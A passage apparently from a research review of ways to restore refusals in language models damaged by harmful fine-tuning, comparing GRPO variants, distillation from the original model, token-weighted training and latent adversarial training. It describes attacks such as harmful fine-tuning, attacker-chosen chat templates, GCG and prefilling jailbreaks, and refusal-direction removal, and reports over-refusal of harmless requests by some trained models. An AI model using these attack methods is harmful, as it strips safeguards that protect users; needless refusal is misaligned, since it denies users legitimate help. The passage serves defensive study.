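With groups of eight, this is over 99% when *p* is 0.5, 15% when *p* is 0.02 and 0.8% when *p* is 0.001. Harmful fine-tuning can easily push attack success to 98% or more, so a badly damaged model would learn nothing about refusing from most of its groups.

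Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, found that when they trained reasoning models on harmful prompts, about half of the groups of eight answers were entirely unsafe, and the unsafe answers became more varied. GRPO often includes a bonus for varied answers and a penalty for moving away from a reference model, and only these two terms remain when the advantages vanish. Chen and colleagues prove that if the model can reach only harmful answers with equal rewards, these terms flatten the distribution over those answers. With equal weight on both terms, two harmful answers with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 would move to 0.75 and 0.25.

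*DeShortcut-Align* (2026) leaves out the prompts that produce uniform groups. This saves computation, but when repairing a model it would discard the requests that the model most needs to learn to refuse.

### Two ways around the stall

Chen and colleagues add an SFT term to GRPO, so that the model has a safe answer to imitate for each harmful prompt even when all its own answers are harmful. Their method, Beacon, also drops the answers with the least contrast in reward, rewards helpfulness on harmless prompts and keeps the model close to its original behaviour on those prompts. The table gives results for Qwen3-8B, including those for SFT with *ThinkSafe*, which supplied Beacon's safe answers.

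| | Harmful answers, HarmBench | Harmful answers, WildJailbreak | Over-refusal | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 35.1% | 38.4% | 0.4% | 76.1 |
| DPO | 31.9% | 34.9% | 2.0% | 78.9 |
| GRPO | 27.7% | 30.1% | 2.0% | 78.1 |
| SFT and GRPO | 23.2% | 23.2% | 1.6% | 78.7 |
| *ThinkSafe* (SFT) | 9.1% | 7.4% | 1.2% | 78.4 |
| Beacon | 4.0% | 2.0% | 1.2% | 80.6 |

Beacon did best, but SFT on good safe answers achieved most of the improvement without reinforcement learning. On the smaller Qwen3-4B, plain GRPO increased the share of harmful answers on StrongREJECT from 8.3% to 32.0%.

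How much each part of Beacon contributes is unclear. Adding the safe answers raised the share of safe responses to harmful prompts from 24% to 50%. But the same table lists an average error of 2.36% and an over-refusal rate of 14.4%, which appear inconsistent. Elsewhere in the paper, over-refusal is one of the four measures in that average, so a rate of 14.4% would make the average at least 3.6%.

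In *CHASE*, Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026) use SFT after GRPO instead of during it. They trained one model to rewrite harmful requests until Llama-3.1-8B complied, then used GRPO to train Llama to refuse about 800 of these rewrites. The reward was 0 for a harmful answer and between 0.55 and 1 for a refusal, depending on its quality. GRPO raised the share of rewrites that Llama refused from 0% to 48%, so training did not stall completely. They then sampled many answers from this partly trained model and used its best refusals for SFT. Where the model had produced no refusal, another model wrote one.

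Markasserithodi and colleagues also included requests that Llama already refused, and they say these gave almost no training signal either. This doesn't follow from the formula, because their reward grades refusals by quality, and dividing by the standard deviation turns even small differences in grade into full-sized advantages. Such groups do train the model, but they improve the quality of its refusals rather than making it refuse more often.

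Across five kinds of jailbreak not used in training, the mean StrongREJECT score fell from 0.48 to 0.27. The paper reports no false refusals on 100 ordinary requests, but on XSTest the trained model complied with only 44% of the safe prompts, and with only 8% of the safe prompts set in contexts such as games and fiction. Its score on the conversation benchmark MT-Bench fell from 7.42 to 5.50.

Chen and colleagues gave ordinary safety training to reasoning models, and Markasserithodi and colleagues strengthened an intact Llama, so neither team started from a model that had lost its refusals through harmful fine-tuning. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (Glass, Tucker and colleagues, 2026) has the nearest thing to a test on damaged models. After ordinary reinforcement learning, models whose refusals had been edited out refused only 7% of harmful requests, but that training used a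 different algorithm and wasn't meant as a repair. For a damaged model, it would probably be sensible to restore some refusals with SFT first, so that GRPO has mixed groups to learn from.

### How concentrated refusal becomes

Two models can refuse equally often through very different internal mechanisms. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) trained three base models to refuse using three methods: SFT, SFT on answers that first reason about whether the request is safe, and ORPO. The table gives attack success on WildJailbreak and StrongREJECT, and over-refusal on XSTest.

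| | | WildJailbreak | StrongREJECT | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Base | 55.5% | 65.5% | 6.0% |
| | SFT | 47.8% | 34.3% | 59.6% |
| | SFT with reasoning | 45.3% | 6.7% | 42.8% |
| | ORPO | 21.8% | 1.2% | 34.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Base | 59.1% | 72.1% | 0.4% |
| | SFT | 44.2% | 31.0% | 36.0% |
| | SFT with reasoning | 38.6% | 7.9% | 0.8% |
| | ORPO | 3.4% | 0.0% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | Base | 51.2% | 33.3% | 17.2% |
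| | SFT | 35.3% | 7.4% | 62.4% |
| | SFT with reasoning | 36.6% | 4.3% | 24.0% |
| | ORPO | 18.8% | 3.8% | 32.0% |

ORPO had the lowest attack success in every case and refused fewer harmless requests than plain SFT. It looks like a better choice here than it did in *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, but the training data favoured it. Both kinds of SFT used 4,000 safety examples and 16,000 harmless ones, while ORPO used 11,179 pairs built from the safety dataset. The paper's claim that only the training objective varied is therefore wrong.

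Nguyen and colleagues tested which parts of each model produce refusals. They ran the model on a harmful request, replaced one component's output with its output for a harmless request, and measured how far the model's preference moved from refusing to complying. A score of 1 means that the replacement removed the entire preference for refusing, and a negative score means that the component had been weakening that preference.

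In Llama, the largest effect after plain SFT came from a single attention head (a component that moves information between tokens), with a score of −0.33. Refusal was most concentrated after SFT with reasoning, where one MLP layer scored 0.90, while after ORPO the effects were spread over several MLP layers. In Gemma 2, SFT and ORPO both spread refusal fairly evenly, with scores between 0.24 and 0.47, while SFT with reasoning spread it unevenly. In Qwen, MLP layers dominated after all three methods. So ORPO doesn't reliably spread refusal out more than SFT does.

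Results for the refusal direction were more consistent. In all three models, the directions after SFT and ORPO were more similar to each other than either was to the direction after SFT with reasoning. Training on rejected answers, as ORPO does, may therefore affect the strength of a model's refusal more than the mechanism behind it.

Nguyen and colleagues link the concentration of refusal in a few components to weakness against jailbreaks. The Llama model with plain SFT complied with 65% of harmful requests framed as role-play, while the ORPO version blocked nearly all jailbreaks. But the team tested only 60 prompts of each type, and the ORPO version had also seen more safety data, so concentration may not explain the difference. They also didn't fine-tune the models again, so we don't know whether refusal spread over many components survives further training any better.

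The paper concludes that no method gave all three properties it considers desirable: refusal spread over many components, safety that steering can strengthen without loss of ability, and behaviour that developers can correct with small edits. The second property depended mainly on the model. Steering Llama towards refusal cut its accuracy on a sample of MMLU questions to between 0% and 4%, while Gemma 2's accuracy hardly changed. The other two properties conflict almost by definition, because if refusal is spread over many components, editing one of them can't change much.

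## Token-weighted training and distillation from the original model

Ordinary supervised repair trains the model to reproduce a written refusal, giving every token equal weight. Token-weighted training gives tokens unequal weight, usually to treat the first few differently from the rest. Distillation instead trains the damaged model (the "student") to match the probabilities that another model (the "teacher") assigns to each possible next token. For a repair, the natural teacher is the original model, from before the harmful fine-tuning.

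### Constraining the first tokens

The five-token constraint that Qi, Panda and colleagues used to protect Llama-2-7B-Chat during harmful fine-tuning is the best-known token-weighted method. Its loss for one example is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \frac{2}{\beta_t}\log\sigma\left(\beta_t\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\right)$$

where σ is the same function as in DPO, π_ref is a frozen reference model, and β_t sets how strictly training holds token *t* to the reference. The gradient shows the effect more clearly. It equals the ordinary SFT gradient for each token, multiplied by

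$$w_t = 2\sigma\big(\beta_t\,[\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}) - \log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})]\big)$$

This weight is 1 when the model being trained and the reference model give the token the same probability. It falls towards 0 as training raises the token's probability above the reference model's, and rises towards 2 as training lowers it below that level.

Qi, Panda and colleagues set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. With β at 0.1 for every token, harmful fine-tuning still raised attack success to 86.2%. With β at 2 for every token, attack success was 0.5%, but a model fine-tuned on school mathematics solved only 2.1% of the test problems, compared with 37.4% under the mixed settings and 41.7% under ordinary SFT. The learning rate also has to rise gradually, because every weight is 1 at first and the constraint has no effect until the model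 has changed. Without this warmup, attack success reached 29.1% instead of 4.6%.

Later methods choose the tokens more carefully. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) constrains the 50 tokens whose probabilities differ most between a safety-trained model and its base model. *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (2025) scores each chunk of a training answer for safety, then trains the model to imitate the safe chunks and stay close to a reference model on the unsafe ones. Zhang and colleagues compared this chunk method with the five-token constraint on a Llama-2 model trained on database queries. Attack success was 15.4% after ordinary fine-tuning, 3.3% with the five-token constraint and 0% with the chunk method, but the chunk method added about ten times as much computing time as the constraint.

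All of these methods act during fine-tuning, on a model that still refuses. When they are used to repair a damaged model, the result depends on which model serves as the reference. Suppose the original model gave the second token of a refusal a probability of 0.9 and the second token of a database query 0.01, and the damaged model reverses these probabilities. With β = 2, the weights are as follows.

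| Reference | Refusal token, after training has raised it to 0.1 | Query token, still at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged model | 0.02 | 1 |
| Original model | 1.98 | 0.0002 |

Neither the damaged model nor the original model suits a repair as the reference. With the damaged model, training on a refusal token almost stops once the token's probability reaches one in ten. With the original model, training on refusals is nearly twice as strong, but the task examples do almost nothing to preserve the customer's skill.

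### Two teachers for two kinds of prompt

Guo, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety*, use both models. Their method, routed distillation (ROPD), starts from the damaged model and trains it on a mixture of harmful prompts and task prompts. On harmful prompts the teacher is the original model, and on task prompts it is a frozen copy of the damaged model. If *q* is the teacher's distribution over the next token and *p* the student's, the loss at each position is

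$$\ell_t = \sum_{v\in K} q(v)\log\frac{q(v)}{p(v)} + \bar q\log\frac{\bar q}{\bar p}$$

where *K* holds the teacher's most probable tokens (50 in one of the experiments), and *q̄* and *p̄* are the total probabilities that the teacher and the student give to all other tokens. This is the KL divergence with the unlikely tokens lumped together.

Here is an example for the first token of an answer to a harmful request, with only two tokens in *K*.

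| | Original model (teacher) | Damaged model | Partly repaired model |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sorry" | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| "Unfortunately" | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| All other tokens | 0.04 | 0.94 | 0.25 |
| Loss | 0 | 2.58 | 0.16 |

SFT on a refusal that begins with "Sorry" would keep pushing that word's probability towards 1 and lowering the probability of alternatives such as "Unfortunately". Distillation stops changing the probabilities once they match the original model's. On task prompts, the loss starts at zero because the student and teacher are identical, and it rises only if the repair begins to change the model's behaviour on the task.

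### The comparison with four other repairs

Guo and colleagues damaged Llama-2-7B-Chat, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it by training them on 1,500 harmful examples mixed with one of three tasks: writing database queries, summarising dialogues or writing shell commands. They tested the models on 700 other harmful prompts and used a larger Qwen model to judge the responses.

The experiments also varied the chat template. The raw template is minimal, the native template is the one the model's developer intended, and the custom template is the attacker's own. A real defender would not know which one the attacker had used.

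The four rival repairs were SSRD, which corrects internal activations; RESTA, which adds a safety vector to the weights; rollback, which moves some weights back towards the original; and soft-SFT, the paper's name for the token-weighted method of Qi, Panda and colleagues. The table gives the results for database queries. The second column lists the attacker's template, then the defender's. The next columns give the share of queries that were exactly right, then the ASR in per cent.

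| Model | Templates | Original model | Damaged, no repair | ROPD | SSRD | Soft-SFT | RESTA | Rollback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Raw, raw | 0.000 / 18.6 | 0.603 / 61.9 | 0.607 / 20.1 | 0.582 / 28.4 | 0.220 / 50.1 | 0.583 / 21.9 | 0.587 / 37.7 |
| | Raw, native | 0.000 / 1.7 | – | 0.596 / 2.1 | 0.239 / 2.1 | 0.369 / 5.9 | 0.374 / 2.3 | 0.570 / 8.4 |
| | Native, raw | 0.000 / 18.6 | – | 0.566 / 28.3 | 0.481 / 46.3 | 0.000 / 49.9 | 0.036 / 53.1 | 0.411 / 28.9 |
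| | Native, native | 0.000 / 1.7 | 0.611 / 62.1 | 0.626 / 2.4 | 0.582 / 3.1 | 0.358 / 6.3 | 0.600 / 6.3 | 0.588 / 30.9 |
| | Custom, raw | 0.000 / 18.6 | – | 0.489 / 19.3 | 0.099 / 40.6 | 0.245 / 49.6 | 0.078 / 66.9 | 0.191 / 19.4 |
| | Custom, native | 0.000 / 1.7 | – | 0.612 / 2.3 | 0.590 / 3.3 | 0.372 / 5.1 | 0.575 / 47.6 | 0.572 / 84.0 |
| | Custom, custom | 0.000 / 0.9 | 0.608 / 65.0 | 0.618 / 0.4 | 0.194 / 0.9 | 0.057 / 5.6 | 0.593 / 62.1 | 0.569 / 87.0 |
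| Qwen2.5 | Raw, raw | 0.056 / 29.6 | 0.683 / 61.0 | 0.691 / 26.0 | 0.682 / 26.0 | 0.462 / 52.4 | 0.684 / 26.3 | 0.676 / 39.7 |
| | Raw, native | 0.000 / 9.3 | – | 0.696 / 6.6 | 0.676 / 7.4 | 0.648 / 30.6 | 0.123 / 6.4 | 0.060 / 15.7 |
| | Native, raw | 0.056 / 29.6 | – | 0.562 / 22.6 | 0.386 / 48.1 | 0.442 / 51.3 | 0.060 / 66.4 | 0.290 / 23.1 |
| | Native, native | 0.000 / 9.3 | 0.696 / 61.6 | 0.696 / 7.9 | 0.671 / 12.1 | 0.642 / 30.3 | 0.694 / 14.9 | 0.685 / 13.3 |
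| | Custom, raw | 0.056 / 29.6 | – | 0.563 / 28.4 | 0.454 / 46.3 | 0.454 / 50.4 | 0.102 / 63.9 | 0.452 / 28.7 |
| | Custom, native | 0.000 / 9.3 | – | 0.716 / 11.1 | 0.706 / 12.0 | 0.645 / 30.6 | 0.712 / 11.9 | 0.677 / 15.6 |
| | Custom, custom | 0.000 / 11.6 | 0.684 / 60.0 | 0.682 / 7.4 | 0.676 / 47.3 | 0.607 / 32.7 | 0.680 / 17.4 | 0.681 / 52.0 |
| Gemma 2 | Raw, raw | 0.000 / 6.7 | 0.683 / 62.1 | 0.682 / 9.4 | 0.372 / 18.3 | 0.011 / 63.7 | 0.353 / 12.6 | 0.673 / 47.1 |
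| | Raw, native | 0.000 / 2.4 | – | 0.685 / 5.6 | 0.221 / 1.3 | 0.637 / 28.1 | 0.633 / 7.4 | 0.043 / 5.4 |
| | Native, raw | 0.000 / 6.7 | – | 0.586 / 11.6 | 0.121 / 6.1 | 0.006 / 64.6 | 0.079 / 45.7 | 0.079 / 41.7 |
| | Native, native | 0.000 / 2.4 | 0.693 / 63.3 | 0.689 / 5.3 | 0.661 / 5.3 | 0.634 / 28.7 | 0.686 / 5.6 | 0.676 / 5.4 |
| | Custom, raw | 0.000 / 6.7 | – | 0.463 / 7.1 | 0.023 / 4.4 | 0.010 / 64.7 | 0.016 / 50.3 | 0.042 / 36.3 |
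| | Custom, native | 0.000 / 2.4 | – | 0.670 / 5.1 | 0.666 / 0.9 | 0.623 / 28.9 | 0.668 / 5.3 | 0.017 / 0.1 |
| | Custom, custom | 0.000 / 49.9 | 0.706 / 63.1 | 0.703 / 9.3 | 0.660 / 21.3 | 0.220 / 51.4 | 0.694 / 10.1 | 0.683 / 50.6 |

ROPD has the lowest ASR of the five repairs, or ties for it, in 16 of the 21 rows, and it never loses the task skill entirely. Guo and colleagues say that the other repairs achieve a lower ASR only by losing most of that skill. That is true in four of the other five rows, but in the fifth, SSRD on Gemma 2 reached 0.9% against ROPD's 5.1%, with almost the same task score. ROPD's advantage is much larger when the templates differ. When both sides used the native template, several repairs did about as well as ROPD, especially on Gemma 2.

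The results on the other two tasks were similar. With the native template, ROPD reduced ASR from about 60% to single digits or the low teens. On Llama's dialogue summaries, for example, ASR fell from 61.1% to 1.6%, and the summary score barely changed.

Small differences in the table mean little. When Guo and colleagues varied the amount of repair data for ROPD, the ASR was 2.4% with 1,500 examples, 9.3% with 3,250 and 1.8% with 6,500. More data is unlikely to have made the repair worse and then better, so separate runs probably vary by several points. The attack, repair and test prompts also came from the same dataset, BeaverTails, which makes the test easier than one with unfamiliar kinds of request. The comparison covers only task score and ASR, so it would not show whether a repair caused a lot of over-refusal.

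### Original weakness and failed repair

In the raw template, Llama 2 answered 18.6% of the harmful prompts before the attack, compared with 1.7% in the native template. ROPD's 20.1% in the first row is therefore close to a full return to the original model's behavior. Gemma 2 is a more extreme case, since the attacker's custom template alone made the original model answer 49.9%. ROPD reduced the damaged Gemma's rate to 9.3% in that template, well below the rate of its teacher, the original model. Exact imitation of the teacher can't explain this, and Guo and colleagues don't discuss it.

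The same baseline changes how to interpret their test of switching templates after a repair. They damaged and repaired Llama 2 in the native template, then tested it in all three templates. The last column shows the difference, in percentage points, between each repaired model's ASR and the original model's in the raw template.

| | Native | Custom | Raw | Raw, above original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
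| Original model | 0.000 / 1.7 | 0.000 / 0.9 | 0.000 / 18.6 | – |
| ROPD | 0.626 / 2.4 | 0.621 / 0.9 | 0.598 / 19.7 | 1.1 |
| SSRD | 0.582 / 3.1 | 0.575 / 1.1 | 0.458 / 22.3 | 3.7 |
| RESTA | 0.600 / 6.3 | 0.584 / 0.6 | 0.351 / 24.1 | 5.5 |
| Soft-SFT | 0.358 / 6.3 | 0.000 / 5.9 | 0.001 / 36.4 | 17.8 |
| Rollback | 0.588 / 30.9 | 0.563 / 2.3 | 0.297 / 42.3 | 23.7 |

Guo and colleagues take the rebound in the raw template as evidence that every repair, including theirs, depends on the prompt. That seems right for soft-SFT and rollback. For ROPD, however, the excess over the original model is about eight prompts out of 700, so nearly all of the rebound comes from a weakness Llama 2 already had. A repair that aims to restore the original model can't be expected to remove that weakness, but a company that lets users change the template would still have to deal with it.

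### Repairing in the wrong template

Each repaired model in the large table was tested in the defender's template, so the rows with two different templates don't show whether the model still complies in the attacker's. Damage is stronger in the template that caused it. After harmful fine-tuning in the raw template, Llama 2 answered about 62% of harmful prompts in that template but only 26.6% in the native one. ROPD's 2.1% in the native template is therefore an improvement on 26.6%, not 62%.

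*Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (2024) had already found this pattern with harmless data. Fine-tuning reduced safety much more on prompts formatted like the fine-tuning data than on prompts formatted differently. The paper recommended fine-tuning without a safety prompt and adding one when the model is in use. That may work for an owner who controls the prompt, but an attacker who controls it can return to the format of the fine-tuning data.

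In a smaller experiment, Guo and colleagues damaged Llama 2 in the native template, repaired it with ROPD in the raw template, and tested it in the native template, which the attacker had used. The model still answered 35.6% of the harmful prompts after 1,500 repair examples and 26.0% after 6,500. When the repair also used the native template, the rates were 2.4% and 1.8%, close to the original model's 1.7%. Repair in the raw template therefore failed, and more data helped only slowly.

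The reverse case worked better. When the attack and the repair both used the raw template, ASR in the native template fell from 26.6% to 2.4%. A repair in one template apparently carries over to another that the harmful training damaged only indirectly, but not to one used in that training.

Guo and colleagues conclude that a defender can use the native template without guessing the attacker's. Their main results support this only for users who also use the native template. Until someone tests native-template repairs against attacks in raw and custom templates, mixing several templates into the repair data and testing in all of them would be safer.

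### Why token-weighted SFT did worse than one refusal

Soft-SFT did badly in this comparison, but Zhang and colleagues repaired similar models with ordinary SFT on a single refusal. The closest match between the two papers is Qwen2.5-7B trained on database queries and harmful examples.

| | Soft-SFT | One refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples in the damage | 1,500 | 100 |
| Repair data | 6,500 examples | 1 refusal, chosen by a search |
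| Loss | Weighted by token | Ordinary SFT |
| Template | Native for attack, repair and test | Ordinary chat format |
| Test prompts | 700 from BeaverTails | 330 from HEx-PHI |
| Judge | Qwen2.5-32B | HarmBench classifier |
| ASR of original model | 9.3% | 12.1% |
| ASR after repair | 30.3% | 10.3% |

The judges and test prompts probably explain little of the gap, because the original model scored about the same on both tests. The template explains some of soft-SFT's poor reputation, since its worst results were in the raw template, which Zhang and colleagues didn't test. But in the native template, soft-SFT reduced ASR to about 6% on Llama 2 and left it near 30% on Qwen, so there must be another cause as well.

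The repair data is a likely explanation. Zhang and colleagues chose their refusal through a search that minimised KL divergences from the same two models that ROPD uses as teachers. Their repair uses ordinary SFT, but the choice of example already contains much of the information that distillation gets from its teachers. Soft-SFT imitated whatever answers its dataset contained, without any such selection.

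Soft-SFT's loss probably made its results worse. Guo and colleagues say they kept each rival method's published set-up, but Qi, Panda and colleagues designed Soft-SFT for models that still refuse. The weights calculated earlier show that using one reference model can either slow the return of refusals or leave task performance unprotected. Soft-SFT's results are consistent with both problems. Qwen and Gemma 2 kept most of their task performance but stayed near 30% ASR in the native template, while Llama 2 refused again but lost about two fifths of its task score.

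The heavier damage could matter as well, since published results conflict on training with one refusal example after 1,000 harmful ones. Guo and colleagues didn't compare distillation with ordinary SFT, so their study shows only that it beats one token-weighted method applied outside its intended use, not that it beats training on well-chosen refusals.

### Whether the student writes its own training text

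ROPD's published algorithm draws batches from a fixed set of prompts and answers, and the student doesn't generate text at any step. This is not on-policy distillation in the usual sense, despite the title of Guo and colleagues' paper. In on-policy distillation, the student generates an answer and the teacher supplies its probabilities at each token of that answer.

The difference could matter for repair. Leong and colleagues found that damaged models often begin a refusal and then drift into harmful content. A student that trains on its own answers would get corrections where it drifts, while a fixed set of answers may never include such drift.

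Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Native Safety Travel?*, compared the two approaches directly, but for safety training rather than repair. The teacher was a small model whose developers had built safety into its pretraining, and the student was an ordinary base model of the same size. After this training, they fine-tuned each student on school mathematics to see how much safety it lost.

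| Safety training | ASR before mathematics | ASR after mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training, no teacher | 2.58% | 14.16% |
| Fixed text written by the safety-pretrained teacher | 0.31% | 15.47% |
| Student's own text, safety-pretrained teacher | 0.16% | 5.16% |
| Student's own text, ordinary safety-trained teacher | 1.78% | 15.82% |

Training on the student's own text helped only when the teacher was also unusual. ROPD's teacher is an ordinary safety-trained model, so a truly on-policy version might not last any longer through later training. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because Shang and colleagues also used opposite directions of the KL divergence in the two approaches. The advantage over ordinary safety training disappeared when a fifth or more of the later data was harmful.

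### The need for the original model

ROPD requires the original model. A firm that adopts someone else's open-weight model can often download the original if it knows which one was used. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a method that might not need the original. The teacher is a frozen copy of the model being trained, with safety instructions in its prompt, and the student writes its own answers. The method chooses the instructions by how often they turn unsafe answers into safe ones. Taking this measurement on a damaged model before training would show whether it had any refusals left for the student to learn from.

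A defender who has the original model and clean task data could more simply discard the damaged model and fine-tune the original again. Guo and colleagues trained such a model on database queries, but used it only as a task teacher. With this teacher, ROPD's task score rose from 0.607 to 0.692, while ASR was 25.3% instead of 20.1%. They don't report the retrained model's own ASR, which is needed to judge whether distillation is worth the extra work. Without a task teacher, the score fell only to 0.563, so the student kept most of the skill because it started from the damaged model.

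Retraining is risky because even harmless data can weaken refusal, and a customer's data may include harmful examples. In *Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough*, Ham, Choi and colleagues (2025) address both problems with a safety teacher model. They train a base model that has had no safety training on the customer's task and the teacher's answers at the same time. They also use the teacher to filter out customer prompts whose activations point along its refusal direction. When half of the 1,000 customer examples were harmful, 0.9% of their model's answers were harmful, compared with 71.3% for a safety-trained model after ordinary fine-tuning. Their model also solved more mathematics problems.

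The filter accounted for most of the drop in the harmful share. When a tenth of the data was harmful, the harmful share was 2.0% with neither component, 2.2% with distillation alone, 0.6% with the filter alone and 0.5% with both. Distillation mainly helped with the task, and adding it to the filter raised mathematics accuracy from 46.5% to 49.0%. The filter caught nearly all the harmful prompts, but on one set of general instructions it also removed 23% of the harmless ones.

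## Adversarial training

Adversarial training teaches a model to refuse under the worst conditions an attacker could create within some limit, whereas ordinary supervised repair teaches it to refuse under the conditions in its training data. Each training step contains two opposing optimisations. The inner one, usually called the adversary, searches for a change that makes the model comply. The outer one adjusts the weights so that the model refuses despite that change. The adversary may alter the prompt, the model's internal activations or its weights.

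Most research on adversarial training hardens models whose refusal is still intact, so it provides little direct evidence about repair. It is relevant here because it targets robustness to unfamiliar prompts and further training, the two tests that supervised repairs most often fail or aren't given.

### Training against a bounded change

Casper, Schulze and colleagues wrote down the objective for latent adversarial training (LAT), in which the adversary shifts the activations at a hidden layer, in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024):

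$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert\le\epsilon} L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Here *f* is the part of the model up to the attacked layer, *g* is the rest, *x* is the request and *y* is the wanted answer. The adversary picks the shift δ, and ε limits its length. The same objective covers attacks on the prompt if the adversary adds δ to the input instead. But text comes in whole tokens, so the adversary can't shift it by a small amount. It must either search through token strings, which is slow, or shift the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the tokens at the model's input.

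To see the effect of the limit, suppose a layer refuses whenever the score *w*·*h* is positive, with weights *w* = (3, 4) and an activation *h* = (1, 0.5) for some harmful request. The score is 5. A shift of length ε can lower it by at most ε‖*w*‖ = 5ε, so the layer still refuses after any shift shorter than 1. Doubling the weights doubles both the score and the effect of each shift, so a shift of length 1 can still stop the refusal. Ordinary SFT can lower its loss by scaling up the weights like this, which makes the model more confident, but resisting longer shifts requires moving the activation further from the boundary between refusing and complying.

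Casper and colleagues' adversary only tries to make the wanted answer less likely. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024), Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues gave it a target, a specific harmful answer that it tries to make more likely. A training step on one harmful request then goes as follows:

1. Run the model on the request and take its activations at the chosen layers.
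2. Calculate which small shift in those activations would most raise the probability of the harmful answer, and add it to δ.
3. If δ is now longer than ε, shorten it to ε. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several times.
4. Hold δ fixed, compute the loss that favours the refusal, and update the weights.
5. Train on ordinary conversations too, or penalise changes in the model's answers to them, so that it doesn't learn to refuse everything.

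Sheshadri and colleagues attacked four evenly spaced layers at once. The table gives attack success rates for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with MMLU scores in the last row. The adversarial version shifts both the embeddings and the hidden layers.

| | Original | Refusal training | Adversarial refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct requests | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PAIR (another model rewrites the request) | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
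| Prefilling (the attacker supplies the answer's opening) | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt (automated search for token strings) | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| GCG (a stronger search of the same kind) | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| GCG with many examples in the prompt | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| MMLU | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |

Refusal training without an adversary achieved most of the improvement, except against PAIR, where it did worse than no training. This training also lowers the probability of harmful answers, so it isn't quite plain SFT. The adversarial version used nine times as much computation. Sheshadri and colleagues estimate that, in some cases, most of the attacks their automatic judge counted as successes may have failed, so the differences of two or three points mean little.

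Attacking activations takes far less compute than attacking text. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the combined method matched or beat R2D2, which searches for adversarial token strings during training, on all but one measure, with over 700 times fewer passes through the model.

### A matched comparison with supervised training

In *Representational Inertia*, Sharma and Trivedi (2026) compared targeted LAT with plain refusal SFT under the same training budget, on an intact Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 70 harmful prompts. They had found that a safety-trained model often complies if they replace its activations at one layer with those of its base model. They turned this into a training method in which the model learns to refuse while layer 10 receives the base model's activations. The base model supplies the adversarial shift, so the method doesn't search for one. They also tested the harmful-prefix training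 of Qi, Panda and colleagues, which teaches a model to return to refusing after a harmful opening.

| | Untrained | Refusal SFT | Harmful-prefix training | Base-model activations | Targeted LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses jailbreaks | 51.0% | 68.5% | 76.8% | 74.6% | 88.2% |
| Refuses with base-model activations | 54.8% | 60.6% | 96.9% | 95.4% | 98.4% |
| Answers harmless requests that look harmful | 87.6% | 85.6% | 74.4% | 77.1% | 36.8% |
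| Answers ordinary requests | 99.0% | 99.3% | 93.8% | 98.6% | 84.6% |
| Follows instructions (IFEval) | 62.5% | 66.5% | 59.7% | 65.0% | 43.1% |

The model trained with LAT refused the most jailbreaks, but LAT also did the most damage to helpfulness. The model refused nearly two thirds of the harmless requests that look harmful and about one in seven ordinary requests. SFT, harmful-prefix training and LAT were each run only three times, and their jailbreak results varied by seven or eight points between runs. LAT's lead of about 20 points over SFT is therefore probably real, but its lead over harmful-prefix training is less certain.

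This side effect may be avoidable. Sheshadri and colleagues' Llama 3 model still answered 99.8% of harmless requests written in the style of harmful ones, although they counted refusals by searching for stock phrases. They tried many limits on the shift before choosing one, and they warn that the choice of data, layers and limit matters a lot. Casper and colleagues also found LAT less predictable than attacks on embeddings, and harder to set up. SFT would be safer for a team with little time to repair a model.

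### How LAT changes the representation of refusal

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025), Abbas, Petrova and colleagues studied how LAT changes a model internally. They compared Llama-2-7B-Chat, with its original safety training, to two copies trained further, one with shifts to its embeddings and the other with shifts to its fourth-layer activations. For each model, they estimated the refusal direction from 100 pairs of harmful and harmless requests, removed it from the activations, and counted refusals on 520 harmful requests. They also applied singular value decomposition to the differences in activations between harmful and harmless requests to see how many separate patterns account for them.

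| | Original safety training | Embedding-space training | LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals after removing the model's own direction | 20.4% | 38.1% | 16.9% |
| Variation in the largest component | 49% | 44% | 54% |
| Variation in the second component | 5% | 5% | 20% |

After LAT, two components accounted for about three quarters of the variation, although Abbas and colleagues had expected LAT to spread refusal over many directions and so make it harder to remove. The direction estimated from the LAT model was also the most effective one for removing refusals from all three models. An attacker who has a LAT model's weights can therefore extract a more effective direction from it than from the original model, and use that direction on related models too. LAT did offer some extra protection against a direction taken from the original model.

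The evidence that LAT leaves a model more exposed than its original safety training did is weak. The gap between 16.9% and 20.4% could be due to chance, since the 95% intervals overlap (13.7% to 20.1% and 16.9% to 23.9%). The gap between LAT and embedding-space training is much too large to be due to chance. It is also unclear whether the concentration explains the result, because most of the extra concentration is in the second component, and removing a single direction should leave much of that component in place. The study covers only one old model and the untargeted form of LAT, and the model's original safety training included more than SFT.

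### Training with the refusal direction removed

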